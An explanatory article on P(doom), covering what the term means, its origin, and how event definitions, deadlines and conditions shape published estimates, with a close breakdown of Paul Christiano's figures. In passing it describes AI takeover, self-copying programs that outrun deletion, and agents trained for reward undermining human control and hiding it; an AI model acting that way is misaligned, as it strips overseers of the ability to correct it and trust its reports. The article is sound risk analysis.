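# P(doom): how people estimate the chance of losing control of AI and of catastrophic social disruption

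## What P(doom) means and where the term came from

P(doom) is the probability that a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, where P is the usual mathematical notation for probability. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. AI researchers, company executives and journalists all quote P(doom) figures, usually as a bare percentage.

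Two of these percentages are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems follow human intentions, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led similar work at OpenAI, gave a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, as quoted in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*.

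Christiano's estimate is more than four times Hubinger's, but one person could hold both without contradiction. Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within a decade that started in 2026. Christiano's includes outcomes where most people are still alive, and its decade starts whenever somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

Both numbers are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes that something will happen. Suppose a woman says there is a 70% chance that her brother will come to dinner on Friday. She reaches that number by weighing his promise to come against his habit of working late. If he calls at noon to say he is leaving early, she raises it. A friend who knows him less well may say 50%, and neither of them has miscalculated. An insurer's figure for burst pipes is different because it comes from counting how often pipes have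 burst.

The woman's 70% can be defined by a bet: she should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he turns up. A bet on human extinction doesn't work this way, since nobody would be left to collect, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), and that each estimate depends on a person's judgement of how fast AI will develop, how hard it is to align with human aims and how well governments will respond. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives an estimate of 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone offering such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

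### The outcomes behind the word

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use "extinction" strictly to mean the death of all human beings, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument that AI could cause extinction has to explain why the last remote groups would die too. Evidence that AI could wreck global institutions does not explain this.

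An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A collapse that took three centuries to rebuild from would cause terrible suffering but would not meet this definition, because the loss would not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so a claim of permanence needs separate evidence. That evidence looks thin for collapse. Grey and Segerie relay an argument that a collapse with no recovery at all is possible but extremely unlikely.

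Disempowerment is the case in which humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. It can happen without an initial disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another to automated systems that seem more reliable. Each handover may be sensible, but together they can weaken the bodies through which people challenge decisions and change the rules, until people keep their formal authority but have no real influence. Delegation is not disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back. An estimate made by listing disasters and then asking which would be permanent omits this route.

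Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control of them. An AI takeover is the extreme form, in which systems that do not share human values end up governing the world. Loss of control can also be much less extreme. For example, a program could copy itself between computers faster than anyone could delete it, without governing anything.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to do harm, with the AI doing what they ask. It is a cause, whereas extinction is a result, but lists of "AI risks" often mix causes and results as though they were alternatives. Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which humans either weaponise AI or lose control of it. Grey and Segerie add systemic causes, in which AI spreading through economies and institutions leads to harm that no person or machine intended. Their examples include mass unemployment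 and a flood of generated content that makes it hard to tell truth from fiction.

Two further outcomes concern the scale of harm, and neither requires it to be permanent. Forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not have qualified, since it killed between 50 and 100 million people out of roughly 1.8 billion, or about 3–6%. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% for catastrophic risks, but they count people affected rather than people killed, and they set no five-year limit. A financial collapse that ruined a billion people but killed few of them could therefore meet their definition but not the forecasters'.

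Catastrophic social disruption is a severe, widespread breakdown of economies, institutions or public order. It may be reversible and may leave most people alive. Examples would include cyberattacks that shut down banks and power grids across several countries for months, or governments falling after most paid work suddenly disappears.

The outcomes fit together like this:

```
EXISTENTIAL CATASTROPHE
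   contains   extinction
              disempowerment
              irreversible collapse

LOSS OF CONTROL
   contains   AI takeover
                 people survive  -> disempowerment
                 nobody survives -> extinction

OVERLAPPING WITH BOTH, CONTAINED IN NEITHER
              global catastrophe
              catastrophic social disruption

A CAUSE that can lead to any of these
              misuse
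```

A takeover can leave people alive, for instance if the AI systems in charge give human welfare some small weight. Extinction can also happen without a takeover. If a group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the AI would still have been under human control. Christiano allows for this sort of outcome, putting 9% on most humans dying for reasons other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war. Extinction and global catastrophe also overlap only partly, because a human population could dwindle to nothing over a century without losing a tenth of its members to early death in any five years.

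Loss of control and social disruption can also happen separately, so a high estimate for one does not imply a high estimate for the other. AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly could still put so many people out of work that public order broke down. The gradual handover described above could also be completed in a rich, peaceful society without any noticeable disruption.

The overlaps also affect the arithmetic. The chance that at least one of two outcomes occurs is

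P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose someone gives a 6% chance to irreversible collapse and a 10% chance to disempowerment. The chance of at least one is 16% if the two never occur together, but only 10% if every such collapse would also leave the survivors disempowered. Adding the separate estimates overstates the total whenever the outcomes can occur together.

### Origin and spread of the term

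The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and in the risks of AI. The expression is easy to coin, so others may well have used it earlier without leaving a record.

Tyler, a sceptic, asked in the comment why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of 0.5 in *Our Final Century* as an example. Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause, and offered as evidence that the world had gone on for thousands of years despite predictions of its end. Another commenter replied that the world's survival so far is no evidence, presumably because nobody would be alive to observe a world that had ended.

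In the years that followed, the term became shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community around LessWrong, and its meaning narrowed to catastrophe from AI. The estimates could help people there decide what to work on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the subject systematically, wrote in an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were easily above 10%. He added that a convincing case for odds below 1% would be reason to drop the subject and work on something else.

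The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more careful estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. His estimate for all causes together was 1 in 6, and for nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape. Because Ord specified both the event and the time period, his estimate is easier to use than most later ones, though people still misquote the 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction.

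Ord started from the expert community's view that AI had roughly a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If all the danger comes from such systems, his 1 in 10 estimate implies a risk of about 1 in 5 once they exist.

Ord also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a reader's commentary on the book, criticizes that margin as surprisingly narrow for such a topic. It also points out that the possible error is lopsided, since a risk of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. A reply to the commentary notes that rounding to the nearest power of ten allows an error of about a factor of three either way (the square root of ten is 3.16). On that reading, Ord was claiming only that his estimates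 were accurate to the nearest power of ten.

Ord defines the outcome his 1 in 10 refers to but not the causes it includes, which are less clear than the period it covers. He concentrates on an AI system seizing control, then mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse as further threats. The same commentary notes that the reader cannot tell whether those threats are included in the 1 in 10, are too small to matter, or have no estimate.

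The estimate also reflects when it was made. Almost four years after the book came out, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that its central scenario did not directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals through their own actions). Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of them, and companies have since done so.

P(doom) reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March. In May, Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about AI, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions "for the past few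 months".

Eisikovits explained the term as the probability of "a large-scale catastrophe", which need not be permanent or kill everyone. Later writers define it differently. Grey and Segerie include extinction, permanent disempowerment and civilisational collapse. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page of quotations from scientists, uses "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the narrowest definition, the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This excludes misuse and any outcome with survivors, but a footnote to the same passage gives a wider definition that covers existentially catastrophic outcomes of any kind.

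In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argued that the term harms the debate, partly because it can refer to a dozen or more different probabilities. He advised people trying to reduce the risk to stop using it, but his advice has had no visible effect.

Public estimates now range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Yudkowsky, with a few people giving more extreme figures at either end. Several of the best-known estimates lie between 10% and 25%, but they agree less than they seem to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them, neither of which mentions extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10–25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20% to AI turning out "catastrophic",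 a figure that partly reflects the chance that people, and not only machines, would turn the technology against humanity.

Such qualifications tend to get lost when people compile lists of estimates. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a large charitable funder of AI safety work, expressed little sympathy for anyone who, supposing transformative AI arrived very soon, put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* gives Karnofsky's estimate as 50%, with a note that this answers "a somewhat related question". Grey and Segerie's list gives 50% without the note. Christiano's estimate is 10–20% in the essay and 46% in the list, very likely because the two numbers are answers to different questions.

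## Fixing the event, the deadline and the conditions

A P(doom) figure works as a forecast only if readers know what event it refers to, its deadline, the assumptions behind it, and whether the person adjusted it for other people's opinions. Changing any one of these can double or halve an estimate even when the person's view of AI stays the same.

### The event and the deadline

In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. Extinction by 2050 is one of the ways in which doom could happen, so dividing one figure by the other gives a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true:

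P(extinction by 2050, given doom) = 9% ÷ 12% = 75%.

The 9% is a minimum, so the 75% is too. Buterin's figures imply that if AI ever dooms humanity, everyone will most likely be dead by 2050.

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post of estimates argued that 75% is far too high. Christiano gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI and 46% to an irreversibly messed-up future. Dividing the first by the second gives 43%. The commenter thought that a figure comparable to Buterin's would be under 30%, because "most humans" is not everyone and because powerful AI might arrive too late. For example, if powerful AI arrived in 2045 and caused extinction in 2054, that would count as doom but not as extinction by 2050.

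Someone can consistently hold both of Buterin's figures if they expect most of the danger to come in the first years of superintelligence and doubt that an AI in control would let people live. But the figures leave at most three percentage points of probability for every catastrophe after 2050 and every future in which people survive without power. If Buterin kept his 9% and accepted a ratio of 30%, his P(doom) would rise to 30%.

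The commenter suspected that Buterin would do something like this on reflection. The commenter's own estimates were 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom. The two therefore almost agree about extinction by 2050, but their figures in a list of P(doom) estimates would differ by a factor of five.

Changing only the deadline can matter just as much. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, over three years. To reach 15%, the risk would have to average about 6% a year in the second and third years.

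That fits Christiano's worry about a sudden acceleration once AI systems can do all AI research themselves. He thinks this could take from several months to several years. Converting a one-year estimate into a ten-year one requires some such view of when the risk will peak.

A deadline counted from the building of powerful AI, like the one on Christiano's 46%, shifts if the technology arrives earlier or later. If a war delayed AI by twenty years, the 46% could stay the same, but his estimate for the next three years would have to fall.

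### Timelines and danger

If only advanced AI could cause the event, its probability by a deadline T is the product of two others:

P(event by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(event by T, given advanced AI by T).

The probability that advanced AI exists by T is a forecast of technical progress, often called a timeline. The other factor is a judgement of how dangerous the technology would be. People who agree about the danger can still report very different values of P(doom) because their timelines differ.

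Suppose an engineer and an economist both think that if advanced AI arrives by 2040, it has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Only the engineer expects rapid progress.

| | Advanced AI by 2040 | Catastrophe by 2040, given advanced AI by then | P(doom) by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Economist | 20% | 25% | 5% |

Their estimates differ fourfold, and a listener would probably take the engineer for a pessimist about AI safety and the economist for an optimist. Moving the deadline to 2100 removes most of the difference. If the engineer then gives advanced AI a 96% chance and the economist gives it 80%, and both still put the danger from it at 25%, their estimates are 24% and 20%.

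Yoshua Bengio's 20% came partly from reasoning of this kind. In 2023 he estimated a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If the second estimate assumes that AI has reached human-level abilities, multiplying the two gives more than 25%. To get down to 20%, Bengio must have made some further allowance, perhaps for attacks that fall short of catastrophe.

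A common mistake is to put a danger estimate with no deadline into the formula. For example, *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the post defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Suppose AGI brings a 2% risk of catastrophe in each of the ten years after it arrives, or 20% altogether. Multiplying 50% by 20% gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2034, which is too high because the 20% includes risk from years after 2034.

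That is about twice the right answer. AGI that arrived in 2027 would have existed for seven years by 2034, giving a 14% risk. AGI that arrived between 2027 and 2034 would have existed for three and a half years on average, giving a 7% risk. Each case has a 25% chance, so the total is 3.5% + 1.75%, or about 5%. This error is larger when the deadline is closer.

The formula also leaves out events that need no advanced AI. To include them, one has to add another term:

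P(no advanced AI by T) × P(event by T, given no advanced AI by T).

This term may be tiny for extinction, but it could be large for catastrophic social disruption, since weaker systems could still put many people out of work or help criminals shut down power grids. Suppose the engineer and the economist each give severe disruption by 2040 a 25% chance with advanced AI and a 10% chance without it. The engineer's total is 22% and the economist's is 13%. The gap shrinks from fourfold to less than twofold because slow progress reduces the risk of takeover much more than the risk of disruption by ordinary AI.

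The danger can also depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives early, researchers have less time to make it safe and governments have less time to prepare. Someone who revises their expected date to ten years earlier may therefore need to raise their estimate of the danger as well.

### Conditions

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has a P(doom) of 50% that has been published both with and without a condition. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes that there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI, and he states no condition. He says that he is not claiming precision and that the number reflects basic disputes about AI safety that he doesn't expect anyone to settle in time. Wikipedia's list of P(doom) values has the same 50%, with a note that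 it applies only if someone creates superintelligence.

The condition probably makes little difference for Irving. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects superintelligence within roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. If he were 90% sure that somebody will build it, a conditional 50% would become 45% without the condition. The condition matters much more for a reader who accepts Irving's view of the danger but gives superintelligence only a 20% chance of ever existing. That reader's P(doom) from this source should be 10%. Irving also wants governments to slow AI development now. If they did, and superintelligence never came, the conditional 50% would not apply to what happened instead.

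Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is unconditional, so it also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Someone who combined Irving's 50% with a 10% chance of superintelligence within the decade would get 5%, half of Hubinger's minimum.

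Christiano's statement of September 2026 contains estimates of both kinds. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment (better methods of making AI pursue the aims people intend). "Expect" presumably means a probability above one half. His estimate without that condition is 15% over three years. It can be lower because superintelligence may take longer than three years to build, and alignment may improve in time. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, argues similarly that smarter-than-human AI will bring catastrophe if companies develop it this decade. It proposes not building such systems, so a person could accept the whole argument and still have a low P(doom) if they expected governments to adopt that remedy.

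Assumptions about human effort are harder to state. In his 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build, rather than by systems that other AIs build later, at 15%. In the comments he wrote that this would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. On these numbers, the efforts he expected would reduce the risk by about 70%. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

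Christiano also wrote that "no effort" did not seem "a fully coherent counterfactual" and that the answer depended heavily on what one meant by it. A company that stops its AI from deceiving customers may only want a better product, but its work could also make a takeover less likely. Anyone who assumes no effort has to decide whether the company still does this work, and whether police and armies may use AI to enforce the law against other AI. Christiano allowed for such uses and ruled out a wave of new anti-AI laws, but other people could make different choices and get a different number.

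Christiano was answering a commenter who put the risk at over 95% if AI governance were absent or mostly ineffective. The commenter later explained that this meant whatever measures people try prove insufficient for the actual risk. This largely assumes the outcome being estimated, since insufficient measures prevent a catastrophe only by luck. The 95% and the 50% therefore rest on different assumptions. Christiano still saw a real disagreement, because he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, while the commenter was confident that it would be hard to prevent.

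*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on LessWrong, recommends giving at least two numbers, one for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for the risk overall. The difference shows how much someone relies on better techniques, delay or a competent response. One commenter objected that companies will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional number may greatly overstate the risk, and people will quote it as a forecast anyway. This is a good reason to print the two numbers together but a weaker reason to drop the conditional one, because readers cannot tell from the overall number alone whether someone thinks superintelligence is fairly safe or thinks it is deadly but unlikely to be built soon.

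### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

In 2024 Hinton said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, a remark that *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also quotes. He explained that he does not usually give this figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that the 10–20% newspapers attribute to him takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

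Hinton's figure above 50% is an independent impression, which is what a person concludes from the arguments alone. His 10–20% is an all-things-considered estimate, which also treats the opinions of other informed people as evidence. Taking those opinions into account cut his number by a factor of at least two and a half. If his own view were exactly 50% and the people he listens to averaged 5%, an estimate of 15% would give his own view a weight of a little over a fifth.

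Someone deciding what to do has good reason to prefer the all-things-considered estimate, since other people may have noticed things that one person missed. But it can mislead someone who is comparing or combining opinions. Suppose one researcher privately believes the risk is 50% and four colleagues believe it is 6%. If they talk and each report the average, about 15%, a journalist who interviews them will find that all five agree and won't learn that one of them is much more worried than the others. Anyone who then treats the five answers as independent evidence will count the same opinions several times.

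The adjustment also depends on whose opinions a person considers. Hinton used the opinions of people he knows, and different acquaintances could have led him to a different number. Christiano warned readers in 2023 that only his 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his daily work. He did not recommend deferring to that figure, let alone to his others.

"All-things-considered" has a second meaning. In the LessWrong post on not using P(doom), it means a forecast without special conditions, one that allows for everything people might do about AI. Such a forecast can still ignore other people's opinions. Christiano used the phrase for his 4% and 15% estimates, and a reader cannot be sure whether he had adjusted them towards the views of others.

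### Wikipedia's table of P(doom) values

In late 2026 Wikipedia's article on P(doom) had a table of estimates from 39 people. Footnotes supply some missing details, but most entries have no deadline, stated condition or definition of the event.

| What the table shows | Entries |
|---|---|
| A deadline that anyone can put on a calendar | 15 (by 2100), Evan Hubinger (within ten years), Roman Yampolskiy (within 100 years) |
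| A deadline that runs from the building of powerful AI | Paul Christiano |
| An explicit "if" | Geoffrey Irving (superintelligence exists), Holden Karnofsky (transformative AI arrives very soon) |
| A range that excludes only the extremes | Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike (both 10–90%) |
| Only a statement that the risk is above zero | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis |
| Whether the figure is an independent impression | Geoffrey Hinton |
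| No date for the estimate | nine people, including Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The entry closest to a complete forecast comes from a software engineer who goes by the name 15. It puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at less than 1%, taking into account how people will probably intervene. Some other entries omit a deadline given in their source. Ord's 10% appears without his 100-year period, and Buterin's 12% appears without his 9% for extinction by 2050. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the AI company Stability AI, set no deadline for his 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes it with the words "Given an undefined time period".

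The dates need checking too. The table dates the 5–50% estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but that is when someone retrieved the source page. Legg gave the estimate in a written interview in May 2011, almost twelve years before GPT-4 came out. The table dates Ord's estimate to 2023, although his book came out in 2020. Only five of the 39 entries date from 2026.

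An old estimate may not reflect what the person who gave it thinks now. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to above 80% in two years, according to a note in the table. Christiano's entry still lists his 2023 figure of about 50% and omits the two estimates he published in September 2026.

Ranges in the table can mean different things. Karnofsky's range of 10–90% is meant only to rule out confident answers, so its midpoint can't be taken as his best guess. Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called it worth careful research. The table lists both remarks as ">0%". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom", so his range covers several events, each of which could have a fairly exact probability.

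Even a careful footnote can misstate the event being estimated. The note on Christiano gives about 20% for human extinction, but his estimate was for the death of most humans, and he explained in a comment that "most" meant more than half. A worse error appears in a copy of an older version of the table, which lists Bengio at 50%. That looks like his estimate for human-level AI within a decade, which was one of the inputs to his 20%.

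An average of the whole column would have no clear meaning, since it would mix extinction with vaguer disasters, conditional estimates with unconditional ones, and estimates from 2011 with estimates from 2026. Comparing two entries can be almost as misleading. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with Irving's 50%, so the two men may agree even though their entries look far apart.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, publishes a similar list that includes familiar dangers for comparison, such as one trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Each of these has a stated period or number of attempts, but an estimate such as Musk's 20% has neither. That 20% amounts to about 7% a year if it covers three years, or about 0.7% a year if it covers thirty.

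## Separating loss of control from other catastrophes in one person's estimate

Even a forecast with a clear event, deadline and set of conditions may not show how much of the danger comes from losing control of AI. In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for AI takeover, mass death and irreversible damage to humanity's future.

### What makes up Christiano's 46%

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. He answered that the question has many versions and that listeners tended to confuse dying with having a bad future. He saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction, such as one where AI systems take over but don't kill everyone.

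His broadest estimate was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He split this estimate into three parts, then split the takeover part further.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 48% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% | 33% |
| – by smarter AI systems that those systems build | 7% | 15% |
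| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | 20% |
| Irreversible damage of some other kind | 15% | 33% |
| Total | 46% | 100% |

The 9% is for events such as a more destructive war or worse terrorism, whether caused directly by building AI or occurring in the period of rapid change soon afterwards. Christiano's examples for the 15% in the last row were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments while technology advances too fast. These could happen even if the AI systems always obeyed their owners.

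Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points, and other outcomes account for the remaining 24, slightly more than half. One well-informed commenter, who put the same event at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's total was closer to 20% than to 50%. They also asked what to call the 46%, since "AI risk" seemed a poor name for an estimate that Christiano mostly attributed to other things.

The split matters when deciding what to work on. Research on making AI systems do what people intend could reduce the 22%, but it might do little about a war or a dystopia that people create with obedient AI. Another commenter noted that the "going crazy" category looked about as large as takeover and far more neglected, so working on it might be a good way to reduce risk. A further comment suggested that it would be harder to influence because it would come later, when people already had a lot of superhuman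 AI labour to help them.

The table includes catastrophic social disruption only if the damage is permanent or most people die. If AI put half the workforce out of a job and governments fell, but people rebuilt their institutions within twenty years, Christiano's 46% would not include that outcome. The chance of catastrophic social disruption could therefore be higher than his total.

### Takeover and mass death

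Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, made up of 11% through takeover and 9% without it. Adding that 20% to his 22% for takeover would count the 11% twice. The chance of takeover, mass death or both is 22% + 9%, or 31%.

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans are still alive after ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
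| No takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

More than half of the 46%, then, consists of futures where most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a minimum of 50% for the chance that a takeover would kill most people. The chance could be higher because, as the commenter who drew a diagram of the estimates pointed out, the 11% only includes deaths within ten years of powerful AI. A takeover could happen in year eight and kill most people in year fifteen. If such late deaths had a 3% chance, the result would be (11% + 3%) ÷ 22%, or 64%.

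Christiano replied to a related question that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. But his answer is about when a takeover would happen, and the deaths could come much later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, might be 1 to 5 years away, but extinction 10 to 20 years away. On those numbers, people could live for 5 to 19 years after losing control, and a ten-year count would miss many of the deaths.

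Christiano thought that whether people survived an AI takeover depended mainly on the systems caring about humans a small amount, perhaps because of ordinary morality or because their values turned out complicated and messy. He had not thought deeply about the question. He wrote that it mattered whether the chance of everyone literally dying was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to his own priorities, since a world run by AI systems that care little about people would be bad for people even if they survived.

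Christiano used the same 9% for two different outcomes. In the 20% estimate, it is the chance that most humans die without a takeover, but in the 46% estimate he labelled it as extinction. He had assumed that the two were about equally likely and later called this imprecise. A war that killed 60% of humanity, but from which the survivors recovered, would count toward the 20% but not the 46%. If such cases made up a third of the 9%, the 46% would fall to 43%.

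Christiano's 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies in the decade after powerful AI should also put his chance of a global catastrophe in that decade at 20% or higher. A global catastrophe has to kill more than 10% of people within five years, and if more than half died over ten years, at least one of the two five-year halves would easily pass that threshold. Christiano added that 20% was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die on average, which would be about 1.6 billion people today.

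### How precise the estimates are

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, which is less precise than rounding 46% to one significant figure, 50%. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% on another, normally without having learned anything new in between.

A commenter proposed treating each day's answer as a random draw from a range. Somebody whose answers ran from 33% to 66% and averaged 50% could report the average and the range instead of that day's answer. This would show how much their answers vary, although a stable average can still be wrong.

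Christiano's numbers are too rough to establish that slightly more than half of the danger comes from something other than takeover. Moving three points from the last row of the table to takeover would reverse that result. The numbers do support the looser claim that he regarded catastrophe without takeover as about as likely as takeover, and would have done so on most days.

### A commenter who expects less catastrophe without takeover

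Another commenter under the post gave 24% for takeover and 31% for doom, so the remaining 7 points come from other causes. The commenter started by estimating a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, and a 40% chance that AI would take over first. The commenter also gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, for instance with weapons that AI had helped to design.

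The commenter then set aside 33% for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can sensibly turn into odds. Here it was the chance that events would not fit any of the categories. The commenter did not write out the multiplication, but this version reproduces the published figures:

```
fits none of the categories                  33%
misuse catastrophe     67% x 10%           =  7%
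takeover               67% x 90% x 40%     = 24%
no catastrophe         67% x 90% x 60%     = 36%

doom  =  24% + 7%  =  31%
```

Without the 33%, the chance of doom would be 10% + 90% × 40%, or 46%. This matches Christiano's total, but takeover would account for 36 of the 46 percentage points, compared with 22 in his estimate. A table of P(doom) values could therefore list the same number for two people with very different worries.

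The 33% for unclassifiable futures also makes the 31% harder to interpret. The commenter's P(doom) is 31% if none of those futures is catastrophic and 64% if all of them are. The commenter didn't say what share of them to count as doom, so a reader who wants one number has to decide.

The commenter's estimate for deaths was close to Christiano's. In about half of the takeovers the commenter imagined, many people went on to live fairly reasonable lives. Half of 24% is 12%, and adding the 7% for misuse gives 19%, near the top of the commenter's 15–20% estimate for everyone dying. The commenter thought the similarity to Christiano's numbers mostly showed how little information such estimates contain.

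The commenter thought the main difference was the risk of catastrophe without takeover, arguing that "the world is really robust" and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that the world seemed reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, which have no outer feedback loop to correct them. He presumably meant that people fight a plague or a famine when it happens, while nothing outside a permanent dystopia would push it towards something better. The commenter agreed with the whole reply, so the gap between 24 points and 7 may exaggerate how much they disagreed.

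Taken at face value, though, the two sets of numbers have very different implications for the value of preventing takeover. Suppose someone found a reliable way to prevent it. Christiano's total would fall by less than 22 points, because a world that avoids takeover can still go wrong in other ways. Christiano gives a 78% chance of no takeover, and 24 of those 78 points, or 31%, are futures that go irreversibly wrong. If the futures saved from takeover went wrong at the same rate, Christiano's chance of an irreversibly damaged future would fall from 46% to 31%. The commenter's chance of doom would fall from 31% to 7%.

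The same adjustment applies in the other direction. Christiano told a reader who was confident that takeover is a real and difficult problem that doubling his takeover probabilities might be reasonable. Takeover would then be 44%. The other failures would apply to the remaining 56% and add about 17 points, for a total of 61%. Adding his original 24 points instead would give 68%, which is too high because a higher chance of takeover leaves a smaller chance of a future in which something else goes wrong.

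### Christiano's estimates in 2026

By September 2026 Christiano put the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within the next year and 15% within the next three years. He gave two main reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. First, OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and he thought that within six months of such automation the field could make more algorithmic progress than in almost a decade before it. Second, companies train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide that they had done so. He believed recent incidents had shown that this possibility was more than theoretical.

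He again cautioned that he was using the numbers to state his beliefs and say roughly how big the problem was, and that they did not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of takeover by human-built AI before human mental work becomes basically obsolete. In 2026, he also gave 15% for loss of control, but within only three years. If his total for takeover were still the 22% he gave in 2023, about two thirds of that risk would fall before September 2029. Either he now expects most of the risk to come very soon or his total has risen, and possibly both.

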